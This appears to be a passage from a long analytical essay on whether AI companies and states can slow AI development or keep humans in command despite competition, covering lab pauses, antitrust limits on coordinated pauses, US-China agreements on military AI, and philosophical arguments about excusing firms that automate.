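Amodei described a six-week delay as very substantial in a race where the leading US companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". If a few months means three, the delay would use up nearly half the front-runner's lead. A company's lead can therefore be a rough measure of its individual freedom, since it determines how long the company can slow down before a rival catches up.

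Suppose company A leads. Two other US companies, B and C, are two and three months behind it, and a Chinese developer, D, is eight months behind. Any company that slows down stops completely, while the others keep advancing at the same rate.

| Who stops | Time before an outsider catches A |
|---|---|
| A | 2 months |
| A and B | 3 months |
| A, B and C | 8 months |
| A, B, C and D | No limit, unless a fifth developer is catching up |

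Each additional company that stops gives A more time, so the situation is a race rather than a locked room. But B has little to gain by stopping only with A, because C is a month behind B and would soon overtake it. If C stopped too, B would have much longer before D could overtake it. B therefore has good reason to wait for C, and A and B might fail to start an agreement that all three could sustain.

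The same delay puts a company further behind when AI is improving quickly. In June, Felstead cited an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, a six-week delay would give a rival time to extend that length by about 27%. If AI speeds up AI research further, a three-month lead will mean a larger gap in ability, which will be harder to close.

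This measure may understate a company's freedom, because losing a lead is different from going out of business. OpenAI was already earning much less than Anthropic when it first paused. It can't cover its costs even at full speed, so its survival depends on how long investors will fund its losses. Basu reports that in late September, days after announcing its second pause, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A longer pause might have deterred investors, but nobody has established how long a pause that would take.

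Followers may also slow down when the leader does. Amodei concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field". If rivals copy the leader's methods or hurry to match its releases, they will advance more slowly once the leader stops, and A's lead will last longer than the table shows. This weakens Anthropic's argument that a unilateral pause would only change who is in front.

Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. According to VandeHei and Allen, Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The delay Anthropic has adopted alone is about a sixth to a quarter of the one he wants for every company, which gives some idea of how much longer it would wait if all of them had to.

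### Promises that depend on rivals

In their safety policies, companies also distinguish between what they will do alone and what depends on others. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* once committed the company to stop training if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, whatever its rivals were doing. In the version adopted in February 2026, Anthropic promises a delay only if its leaders think the company is ahead in the race and the risk of catastrophe is significant.

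A promise like this binds a company only while it leads. In the example, A would have to stop if the danger became serious, but it could start again after two months, when B caught up. If B and C had made the same promise, whichever of them moved ahead would have to stop, and the three could keep the frontier roughly where it was until D reached it. But this would work only if everyone knew who was leading. Companies keep their strongest models private for months, so each could honestly conclude that another was leading.

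The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the danger has changed, and to announce any adjustment. Nolan notes that the company has also pledged to pause development of models that reach its "critical" level of risk until it has better controls. OpenAI paused in August without waiting for other developers to stop, and its account of the pause, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, cites early evidence that a coming model might have reached that level for hacking.

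Anthropic said in its June essay that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so too and it had a way to verify what its competitors were doing. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as being in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without an assurance that the other won't take advantage. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, though, assurance isn't enough, because each company would still do best to carry on even if the other slowed down.

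If Anthropic means what it wrote, its position is closer to that of the firms in Banerjee and Wang's model, which have a reason to keep their promises. But a company planning to cheat would make the same offer, so we can't tell from the offer which situation the industry is in. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, asked all labs to pause for six months, and none did. Felstead says this was because they weren't confident that others would follow. Amodei says a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

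### Whether competitors may lawfully agree to stop

Even companies that trusted each other might hesitate to sign an agreement, because US competition law generally prohibits rivals from jointly restricting what they produce. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they usually treat a joint limit on output as illegal per se, without considering the reasons for it. Felstead argues that a coordinated pause has the form of such a limit, since the companies would agree not to develop and release products.

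The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which evaluators test each leading model for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other developers, who stop work on similar models. They all resume once they have dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal contract between the companies carries much more risk. Separate contracts with one shared auditor would be easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still halt another's work.

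To make a pause hold, companies would want firm commitments, a duty to notify one another, inspections and penalties for cheating, but a plaintiff could cite all of these in court as evidence of an unlawful agreement. Safety might not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected an association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. A court might be more sympathetic to an argument about catastrophic risks from AI, but a company could test this only by accepting years of litigation and the risk of triple damages.

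Competition law therefore limits AI companies' freedom to act together but barely affects their freedom to act alone. Tim the ice dancer needs willing partners, but AI companies may have willing partners and still lack legal permission. Because legislators and courts created this obstacle, even critics who insist that only people can make someone unfree should accept that it makes the companies unfree to act together. Legislators can also remove it. Felstead notes that if Congress required developers to stop at specified thresholds, obeying would plainly not be a conspiracy. Amodei similarly writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

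The law explains only some of the companies' inaction. One of them could legally announce a three-month delay and publicly invite others to do the same, provided that they decide separately. If the companies do prefer to slow down when others do, a few such announcements might be enough to bring about a wider slowdown.

### Because China won't

US officials think a pause is impossible for a different reason. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, nothing else would matter.

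The argument concludes that the United States can't slow down because China won't. But even if Bessent is right about China, the United States could pause for some time before falling behind. In the example, the three US companies could stop for eight months before D caught up. In a passage that Berkowitz quotes, Amodei writes that democracies can slow down by as much as their companies' lead over authoritarian states, but that if they slowed down more, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead.

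The US lead over Chinese developers may be too short for the slowdown Amodei wants. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk of disaster. If the lead is less than a year, American companies can't gain that much time by themselves without losing the lead. Governments can lengthen it, though, by making it harder for Chinese developers to catch up. Anthropic's paper on competition with China describes democracies as having a substantial lead in computing power, and Amodei supports keeping export controls. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

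It also matters whether China's refusal could change. American officials who leave China out of the group are like the nine insurers who assume that the tenth will automate, and Chinese officials could use the same argument about the United States. There is reason to doubt that China would join, since Berkowitz found nobody there having a similar moment of alarm in September, and each side would need a way to verify that the other had stopped. But the two governments have taken some first steps. Amodei mentions White House moves to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is far from an agreement to slow down but suggests that some arrangement is possible.

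### A dare and a charge of self-interest

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, responded to the September essays and posts by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that their appeals were either an election stunt or a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

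Daring a company to slow down alone is a fair response to anyone who implies that a company can do nothing alone. It is a poor test of sincerity, because a company in a race might refuse to slow down alone even if it wanted everyone to slow down. OpenAI's second pause and Anthropic's six-week delay partly met the dare. Sacks repeated the charge anyway after Amodei's second essay, this time arguing that big labs can absorb the fixed costs of the proposed rules and small developers can't.

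That objection has some force. Liu reports that in July Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year. A $20 million audit would cost about 0.03% of that, but it could consume everything a startup earns. A law could exempt small developers, though VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and alter. Even if the companies would benefit from a rule, they could still be unable to slow down very far without it.

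How companies respond to proposed laws is a better test than what they say of whether they want to be free to refuse automation together. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accuses technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cites OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. A company that blames its rivals for its own speed has a weaker case if it also opposes rules that would bind those rivals. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubts Anthropic's June proposal itself, saying in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, "I don’t think it’s a genuine call to slow down."

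Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects to letting the industry design its own oversight. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that the government requires banks to have those supervisors and backs the requirement with heavy fines. He predicts that evaluators who share an office with Anthropic's staff and earn a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for jobs there, and he compares the arrangement to the relationship between the accounting firm Arthur Andersen and its client Enron.

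Karpf goes too far in saying that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, since even the September essay called on governments to make other companies match Anthropic's commitment. His objection still applies to a slowdown that the companies arrange among themselves. It would give people more time to understand AI systems, but might leave everyone outside the companies with no say over how much to slow down, for how long or on whose evidence.

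### Which companies are in a race

The pattern depends on how long the slowdown lasts and who takes part. The table below assumes, as Amodei suggests, that the leading US companies are a few months apart and that they lead Chinese developers by more than that but less than a year.

| Length of slowdown | Could one leading US company keep its place? | Could the leading US companies together stay ahead of China? | Could all leading developers keep their places? |
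|---|---|---|---|
| Several weeks | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Several months | Probably not | Yes, until the lead runs out | Yes |
| A year or two | No | No | Yes, if newcomers also slow down |

A company can delay by several weeks on its own, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both done so. A delay of several months would require the US companies to suspend their race with one another, which they could do without China. For the year or two that Amodei would like, the race includes Chinese developers, so an agreement among US companies alone would probably not be enough. None of these companies is in the position of the people in Cohen's locked room, because there is no fixed limit on how many companies can be careful.

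These answers concern keeping a place at the front. To claim that they have no acceptable alternative, the companies would need to show more than that slowing down would lose them that place. No leading developer has slowed down for long enough to find out whether it would lose its investors and customers or only its lead. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, which presupposes that it could stop alone, whatever the consequences.

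A slowdown also needs more participants the longer it lasts. If A, B, C and D all stopped, a fifth developer 15 months behind A would catch up in 15 months, perhaps sooner if it could learn from models already on sale. A two-year agreement would therefore have to include developers that nobody now considers leaders, some of which may not exist yet.

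## States that want to keep humans in command

Costa Rica abolished its army in December 1948, after a short civil war, and still doesn't have one, but it does have allies. Later that month, armed exiles crossed the border from Nicaragua, and Costa Rica appealed to the other members of the Rio Treaty. Under the treaty, American states, including the United States, treat an attack on one as an attack on all. The Organization of American States sent investigators, and the incursion ended. When another force invaded in 1955, the United States sold Costa Rica four fighter planes for a dollar each.

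Another small member of the treaty could have given up its army too, but if every member had done so, nobody would have had planes to sell. The same applies to a state that keeps its army but refuses to automate command decisions that its rivals hand to faster AI systems. It may stay safe despite deciding more slowly, as long as a stronger ally deters an attack.

Costa Rica relies on international law as well as an ally's forces for protection. When Nicaragua sent troops into a disputed border area in 2010, Costa Rica took the case to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in its favour in 2015.

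### How many allies can shelter

An alliance can resemble Cohen's locked room more closely than the insurance market does. Suppose ten equal allies each have forces worth 10 on some scale, and the alliance needs 80 to deter a rival. Keeping human commanders makes an ally's forces slower and halves their value. Four allies could refuse automation, leaving exactly 80, but a fifth refusal would leave 75. Each ally is therefore free to refuse as long as fewer than four others do, but the ten are collectively unfree to refuse. An ally that abolished its army, as Costa Rica did, would remove all 10, so only two allies could do that.

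This limit remains even when everyone refuses, unlike the one in the insurance example. If all ten allies refuse, their forces are worth 50, and the rival is as dangerous as before.

But most alliances are unequal, which changes who is free. Suppose one ally has forces worth 64 and the other nine have 4 each. All nine smaller allies could refuse together, leaving the alliance with 82, but the strong ally couldn't refuse even alone, because that would leave 68. The ten still can't all refuse, but the smaller allies don't share in this unfreedom in Cohen's sense, because each would still be free to refuse if the other eight did. Their problem is that they depend on the strong ally. In republican terms, it has dominating power over them, because it could withdraw its protection or make them buy its software to keep that protection.

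Sheltering also doesn't guarantee human control. A small state might keep officers in charge of its own troops while an ally's software decides which aircraft to shoot down over its capital. The officers would keep their posts but couldn't correct or reverse the most important decisions.

The rival's choice also affects how many allies can refuse automation. If the rival also returned to human command, the alliance might need only 40 to deter it, and all ten allies could refuse with 10 to spare. The ten are in a locked room only if the rival's choice is fixed, whereas if the rival could be persuaded to refuse, all eleven states are in a race.

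### Rivals with nobody to protect them

Two hostile states with no one to protect them may both prefer human command, yet each may fear that the other will automate and win a war. This is a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. They could both refuse to automate if each could check quickly enough that the other was refusing too.

How quickly a state must detect and match a rival's cheating depends on how long the cheating takes. Suppose a state would need 12 months to automate its forces secretly, while its rival would need four months to find out and six more to catch up. The rival could respond in ten months, so it could safely keep its human commanders until it saw evidence of cheating. But if the first state's weapons already had the necessary software and needed only a change of settings, it could cheat over a weekend, and no inspection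 would be fast enough.

Human command is harder to verify than the size of an arsenal. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they can't show whether an officer considers each target or approves everything the software suggests. Inspectors might do better by checking equipment that is slow to change. A drone with no communications link can't wait for a person's approval once launched. But a link doesn't prove that anyone uses it, and radio jamming gives armies a good reason to build drones that work without one.

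### Dafoe on competition over the long run

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe gave a general reason to expect refusals like these to fail in the long run. He defended a limited form of technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own path and shapes society more than society shapes it. Historians who study a single invention often find that people could have designed or used it differently. Dafoe argued that these historians and the determinists can both be right, because they describe different scales. A particular government may have a choice this year, but across many states and decades, military and economic competition favours whatever brings wealth and power. States that adopt it tend to grow stronger, while the others tend to copy them, lose influence or be conquered.

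Suppose 50 states refuse a useful military technology, and in each decade a fifth of those still refusing give in or are conquered. In any one decade, four out of five keep refusing, but only about 16 of the original 50 are still refusing after 50 years, and about five after a century.

Japan's history fits this pattern, because the country could restrict foreign contact and gun-making only while stronger navies stayed away. The Tokugawa shoguns did so for more than two centuries, and Japan's weapons fell behind Europe's. In 1853, American warships arrived and pressed Japan to open its ports. Twenty years later, a new government introduced conscription to build a European-style army.

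Dafoe's argument describes a race more than a locked room, since every state could refuse at the start, but each refusal becomes harder to sustain once some states have adopted the technology. The argument also doesn't require that anyone was forced at a particular moment, because the large-scale pattern could emerge even if some governments adopted the technology by choice.

In 2024 Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe extended this reasoning to how states are organised internally. They argued that technology helps determine which kinds of state are effective, and that strong competition makes it hard for the others to survive, even if their people prefer them. If automated command won wars, a country that valued human command would eventually have to give it up or accept being weaker.

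*Technological change and the international system* finds that over the past two hundred years, states adopted technology faster when power was less concentrated in a few of them. It suggests this is because leaders want to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion. This is good evidence that competition speeds adoption, but a government that hurries to adopt a technology might still have survived without it.

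### Whether competition selects for automation

Competition doesn't always favour the same kind of state. According to *War interaction capacity and the structures of state systems*, it produces larger but more decentralised empires in low-density systems of states, and larger, more centralised states in high-density ones. So even if competition forces states to adopt whatever is effective, we still need to know what that is. Competition may favour human control, because an army whose software misidentifies friendly vehicles as hostile, or starts a war by mistaking an exercise for an attack, could lose to one whose officers can overrule the software.

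The same work questions whether foreign rivals are the main cause. It argues that competition at home makes leaders try to maximise their resources, however much they face abroad. A ruler might automate an army because soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, then say that a foreign threat made it necessary. An agreement with foreign rivals would do little to change that ruler's mind.

Relations between states can also influence which of them succeed. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, explains that sovereign territorial states gained an advantage over rival forms of organisation partly because they rationalised their economies and could wage war more effectively, but also because sovereignty helped rulers deal with one another. If fighting ability isn't all that matters, states could make human command more viable by reserving intelligence sharing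 or weapons sales for governments that maintain it.

Critics also worry about how determinism affects people who believe it. According to a passage quoted in STS Infrastructures' *What three (or more) quotes capture the critical import of the text?* (2019), determinism "leaves no space for human choice or intervention". This is unfair to Dafoe, who leaves room for choice in the short run and on a small scale. Dotson (2015) raises the more practical question of how citizens come to see certain technologies as unavoidable, and connects that belief with a loss of democratic control. In a race, the belief can help make itself true, because a government certain that its rivals will automate has little reason to propose that nobody automate.

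### The nuclear statement

The presidents of the United States and China have jointly refused to automate one decision. Meeting in Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary made the same point. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

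The sentence affirms a need for human control without defining it, and it isn't a treaty. It doesn't specify what happens if either state breaks it. It also doesn't provide for inspections, so neither government could use it alone to confirm how the other's command system works. It covers only the decision to use the weapons. AI could still analyse radar data and predict that missiles will land in nine minutes, and a president with no time to check the prediction would be in much the same position as the recruiter who approves a ready-made shortlist.

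Neither side appears to have given up much. Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reported Sullivan as saying that the agreement didn't arise from a concern that either country was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. Both countries have missile submarines that are hard to find, so they could retaliate after an attack and have little need for a machine that launches within minutes. Each could probably have kept human control over launches whatever the other did. A state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike has more reason to automate. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that would have let a few surviving officers order retaliation if their leaders were dead.

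In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" and that humans should always be involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent has also said that the United States can't pause AI development because China won't, but he denied that competition between the two countries would affect this agreement. He may be right if the agreement only requires a person to approve the start of a large operation, since approving one takes little time compared with planning it. His denial would be harder to believe if a person had to approve each target.

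Neither the US nor China has explained how their understanding will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that the two governments had agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. The channel could help one side explain that a drone strike was an accident, but the other would still have to decide whether to believe it.

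### The talks in Geneva

Two days after Trump and Xi met, a much larger group of states agreed to work on rules for autonomous weapons, which can identify and attack targets with little or no human oversight. The states belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reports that they pledged further discussions to develop rules within two years, but left open whether they would be legally binding. For now, the pledge doesn't require any state to give up a weapon or keep a person in command, so there is no compliance to verify.

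About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Any of the convention's 128 parties can block a rule. If the 100 could all refuse autonomous weapons, Cohen's ratio would be about 0.78, which would suggest that the parties are nearly free to refuse together. But the ratio counts every state equally, and AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) describes the reluctant states as the ones that have the technology. A refusal by 100 states without such weapons would do little to reassure a country that faces one of the reluctant states.

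The 100 states could write a treaty of their own. Some observers and former military officials quoted by The News International think states should be ready to consider a process outside the convention. Governments did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997, and most of the world has joined that treaty, though the United States, Russia and China have not. A similar treaty might make autonomous weapons less respectable and harder to sell. Its members could refuse the weapons together, but those with powerful enemies still wouldn't have the assurance they need.

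Two of the most powerful states joined the nuclear statement, but neither seemed to want what they would give up under it. The Geneva talks, which concern weapons that armies do want, haven't yet produced a rule. Neither example is good evidence that rivals can refuse together when refusing means giving up something they want.

### How states differ from firms

A company that can't compete can close, and its owners and staff can look for other work. Governments occasionally dissolve a country, as Czechoslovakia's did at the end of 1992, but its people still need protection. So Cohen's reply that a capitalist can stop being a capitalist has no real equivalent for a population threatened with invasion.

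States can make such agreements more easily than firms because few new states can appear. If ten insurers all keep their human assessors, a new insurer could still enter the market and automate. If every existing state agreed to keep humans in command, a new state could form only from their territory, and they could refuse to recognise it unless it joined the agreement. Armed groups and private companies could still build autonomous weapons, but the states would at least know which governments had to take part.

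Misplaced trust can also do much more harm to states than to firms. Suppose a government values mutual refusal at 4, automating while its rival refuses at 3, and mutual automation at 2. If refusing while the rival automates is worth 0, the government does better to refuse only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will refuse too. If the outcome is a military defeat worth −10, it has to be more than 92% sure. The government prefers mutual refusal in both cases, but in the second it needs much better verification before it can safely refuse.

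Defeat can easily meet Cohen's test for an unacceptable alternative, because few people can spread their lives across several countries the way an investor can spread money across 500 companies. Still, a government has to show that refusing automation would make defeat likely, not just that defeat would be terrible. The United States and Russia have nuclear weapons, and Israel is widely believed to have them, so all three are better protected from conquest than most of the countries asking for binding rules. They might lose a distant war or some influence by keeping humans in command, but that is a weaker reason to say they have no choice.

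Automation could also reduce citizens' control over their government, even if it makes the country safer from its enemies. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens, because it would no longer depend on their labour. If the state also no longer needed them as soldiers, it would have even less incentive.

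## Whether competitive pressure excuses a single firm

Firms and governments that say they had no choice about automating are often trying to escape blame as well as explain themselves. There is a simple argument for excusing every firm in an industry and another for blaming every firm. Both rest on a confusion between what each firm could do and what all of them could do together.

### Two arguments that go too far

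The argument for acquittal has two premises:

1. The firms could not all have refused to automate.
2. Nobody is to blame for what was unavoidable.
3. So no firm is to blame for automating.

The country with ten insurers had enough trained assessors for only six of them, so at least four had to automate. Suppose all ten did. The second premise rules out blaming anyone for the fact that at least four automated. It doesn't excuse any particular insurer, because any one of the ten could have hired assessors while enough were looking for work. It could excuse only an insurer that tried to hire after six others had taken everyone available, and no insurer was in that position.

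Ten firms may all be to blame for automating even if only six could have refused together. Suppose a child falls off a jetty while ten adults are standing on it, and the ladder down to the water holds one person. If all ten just watch, none of them can defend herself by pointing out that the other nine couldn't have climbed down with her.

The argument for condemnation starts from the individual firm:

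1. Each firm could have refused to automate.
2. A firm that could have refused is to blame for the result of everyone's automating.
3. So each firm is to blame for the loss of human control over the country's insurance claims.

Here the second premise is the weak one, because a firm can control its own decision without controlling the result. If one of ten equal insurers had kept its assessors, software would still have decided the claims on 90% of policies. Each insurer may well be to blame for giving up human control over its own 100,000 policies. But the fact that it could have refused doesn't settle whether it shares the blame for what the ten did together. In a race, the first premise is false as well, because no firm can refuse alone and stay competitive.

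### Excuses and justifications

If neither argument works, we have to look at each firm's own reasons. A justification denies that the firm did wrong, while an excuse admits the wrong and denies some or all of the blame. In *Being Fully Excused for Wrongdoing*, Bruno argues against the classical view that a full excuse means wrongdoing without fault. Bruno thinks each of the standard excuses (ignorance, duress and compulsion) can affect whether the act was permissible.

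Whether a firm was justified or only excused affects what it should do afterwards. An insurer that was justified in replacing its assessors can leave things as they are, but one that only had an excuse has wronged its claimants and should put that right once it can afford to.

Some firms need no excuse for automating. If software settles claims faster and more accurately, and a person can still reverse its mistakes, automating may wrong nobody. The question of excuses arises when automation deprives people of something they were entitled to, such as a decision that somebody can understand and correct.

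### "We were forced"

Intuitively, people aren't to blame for what they couldn't avoid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* gives the example of Kurt, who steals John's lunch because a bully coerces him. We would normally blame Kurt for stealing, but not if he had to do it.

Harry Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argued that inability isn't what excuses people like Kurt. He imagined a man called Jones who decides to do something for reasons of his own. Someone then threatens Jones with a terrible penalty unless he does that very thing, and he does it. Whether the threat excuses him depends on why he acted:

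- If Jones panics, forgets his earlier decision and acts purely from fear, he isn't responsible for the act, though he may be responsible for having made the decision.
- If Jones would have given in to the threat but actually acts on his original reasons, he is as responsible as if nobody had threatened him.

One could object that Jones was still able to defy the threat and accept the penalty. Frankfurt therefore added a man called Black, who watches Jones and will hypnotize him or manipulate his brain if he is about to decide against Black's wishes. Jones decides the way Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones couldn't have done otherwise, but this doesn't excuse him, because Black played no part in what he did. Frankfurt concluded that inability to do otherwise excuses a person only if he acted *only because* of it.

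Suppose an insurer's board votes in January to replace its assessors because this will raise profits. In June a price war breaks out that would ruin any insurer with assessors, and in July the company dismisses them. By then it has no acceptable alternative, but the price war isn't why it acts. Board minutes or forecasts to investors might reveal its motive. Often the evidence will be less clear, because a board can have two motives that are each sufficient, or its directors can have different motives. The firm's later conduct is also a clue. If it automated only under pressure, it should want to return the decisions to people when the pressure eases, although by then it may have lost those who knew how to make them.

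Nobody threatens anybody in a price war, and some philosophers would say that this rules out coercion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aquinas thought that coercion requires one agent to make something necessary for another. Frankfurt disagreed, and *Coercion* (2026), a course handout on his later work, describes his example of a man at a fork in the road. In one version, somebody threatens to start an avalanche if the man goes left, and in the other, going left would set one off naturally. The man's desire to live is irresistible in both, and Frankfurt saw no reason to consider him less free in one than in the other. By that reasoning, a firm under market pressure could have the same excuse as a firm under threat.

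However, the later work also makes the excuse hard to get. Frankfurt's *Coercion and moral responsibility* (1988) begins with a prisoner who confesses because the police threaten to beat him. A court may throw out the confession as coerced, but the accomplices he betrayed may feel, perhaps rightly, that he should have taken the beating. According to the *Coercion* handout, Frankfurt held that people who give in because it seems most reasonable are under duress but still responsible. He considered them coerced only if they act from a motive they can't control and don't want to act on, such as a pathological terror of bees.

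A board that compares forecasts and takes a vote is almost never in that condition. For a firm, "we were forced" therefore usually works better as a justification, meaning that automating was reasonable given the consequences of refusing. The strength of that justification depends on the harm to others, just as the prisoner's fear has to be weighed against what happens to his accomplices. Avoiding bankruptcy might justify letting software settle claims for cracked phone screens, but it would be much harder to justify letting software refuse to pay for cancer treatment when no doctor can overrule it.

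### "It would have made no difference"

Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, examined the defence of a scientist who develops chemical weapons and says that someone else would do it if he didn't. Most of us wouldn't take this defence seriously from a hired killer or a concentration camp guard. But Glover thought that people who judge acts by their consequences, as he did, would find it hard to answer.

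A firm that cites competitive pressure may mean only that its refusal to automate would have made very little difference, but often the difference seems small only in comparison with the whole problem. Saving one person from a famine is important even if millions of others are still hungry. Similarly, one insurer can't keep a whole country's claims under human control, but if it keeps its assessors, its 100,000 customers can still have a person decide their claims.

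Glover also addressed harms too small for any victim to notice. He imagined 100 armed bandits who raid a village, each taking one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week they have scruples, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the 100 plates. No villager can detect the loss of one bean, so each bandit says he has harmed nobody, yet the villagers go without lunch again. Glover concluded that if 100 such acts together cause a noticeable harm, each person has caused a hundredth of it rather than no harm at all. He called this the principle of divisibility.

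The race to automate in *The AI Layoff Trap* has the same structure. In its worked example of ten firms, a rival might not notice the loss it suffers from one firm's layoffs, but by Glover's principle each firm has caused a tenth of the total damage.

Other results are all or nothing, as in an election, where a single vote changes who wins only if it breaks or makes a tie. A single refusal can also be decisive. In the version of the race where each firm starts with a profit of 0.2, four firms that refuse lose 0.01 each, but if a fifth joins them, all five make a profit of 0.025. The fifth firm can't say that its refusal would make no difference, because the other four may depend on it to make a profit. The first firm to refuse has a better case, since it can't make refusing affordable for any firm on its own.

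People often answer the no-difference defence by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover thought this didn't help. The philosopher David Lyons had argued that once we describe the act fully, we get the same answer whether we ask about everyone or about one person. For the insurers, the full question is what would happen if each automated when its rivals were going to automate anyway. If we leave out the rivals, we get a different answer, but following it can be disastrous. Glover's example is a state that disarms because it would be best if all states did, and is then destroyed because no other state disarmed.

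Glover had more confidence in side effects. A scientist who turns down weapons work on principle may make it slightly less respectable, and can criticise those who accept it without looking like a hypocrite. Small effects can also grow, as when a party that loses votes looks less likely to win and so loses more. An insurer that keeps its assessors could show competitors that this is possible, or keep open a training course that would otherwise close. Acts of independence, he wrote, "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". But he conceded that side effects are not always a strong enough reason to refuse. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might have a good case for taking the job.

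Fairness is a further objection to automating, at least in a race. Glover noted that someone who stops helping to push a car uphill makes the work harder for everyone else, but staying home on election day doesn't make voting harder for others. He found the complaint of unfairness convincing only in the case of the car. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on his essay, replies that not doing your share might be unfair even if it burdens nobody.

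In a race, a firm that automates is like someone who stops pushing, because it reduces the sales of rivals that are trying to hold out. In a locked room, an insurer that automates instead helps the insurers that refuse, by leaving them more assessors or more willing customers. Those insurers have no reason to complain of unfairness on Glover's view, though the automating insurer's claimants may still have a complaint.

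### "Someone worse would have taken our place"

Some firms say that automating made things better, because whoever replaced them would have been less careful. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) considers how developers of large general-purpose AI models might use this defence. It replies that comparing the harm done by two models ignores integrity, since it matters whether we are the ones who build the bad model.

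The reply draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams. In his best-known example, which Glover discusses, a traveller arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot 20 captives. If he shoots one of them, the soldiers will free the other 19. Williams claimed only that it isn't obvious the traveller should accept, not that he should refuse. Glover answered that someone who refuses for the sake of his own integrity may be protecting his moral purity while other people suffer for it.

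Integrity gives a person a better reason to refuse than it gives a company. An engineer who can't in good conscience build a claims system without appeals might be right to resign, even if her replacement would be less careful. But an insurer has no conscience, and its directors should mostly consider what will happen to claimants.

A firm sometimes does less harm by automating than by refusing. Suppose an insurer's software would wrongly reject 400 claims a year, and the company would employ reviewers who catch 300 of them. If it kept its assessors instead, it would soon lose all its customers to a rival with the same software and no reviewers. By automating, it saves 300 people a year from a wrongful rejection. This defence works only as long as the insurer keeps its reviewers. It also fails if the insurer could have kept both its assessors and its customers, because no rival would then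 have taken its place.

The defence can also help create the situation it describes. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) discusses an imaginary company that creates computer emulations of human minds and cites competition to justify mistreating them. If every company reasoned this way, they would intensify the race they feared, which would be weaker if they all ignored the argument. The paper also argues that the leading company has a special duty not to contribute to such a race. That counts against Anthropic's argument that pausing alone would only change who is in front, though Anthropic could still be right about what its rivals would do. When two companies each say that the other would be worse, at least one of them is wrong.

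### "The others were unwilling"

A firm racing to automate may say that it would have refused if enough others had. Goodin (2012), in *Excused by the unwillingness of others?*, considers when this excuse works. Nobody is excused from a duty by their own unwillingness to perform it. If a duty requires several people to act together, the unwillingness of the others can excuse you, but only if you were genuinely willing to do your part if they did theirs, so when everyone is unwilling, the others' unwillingness excuses none of them.

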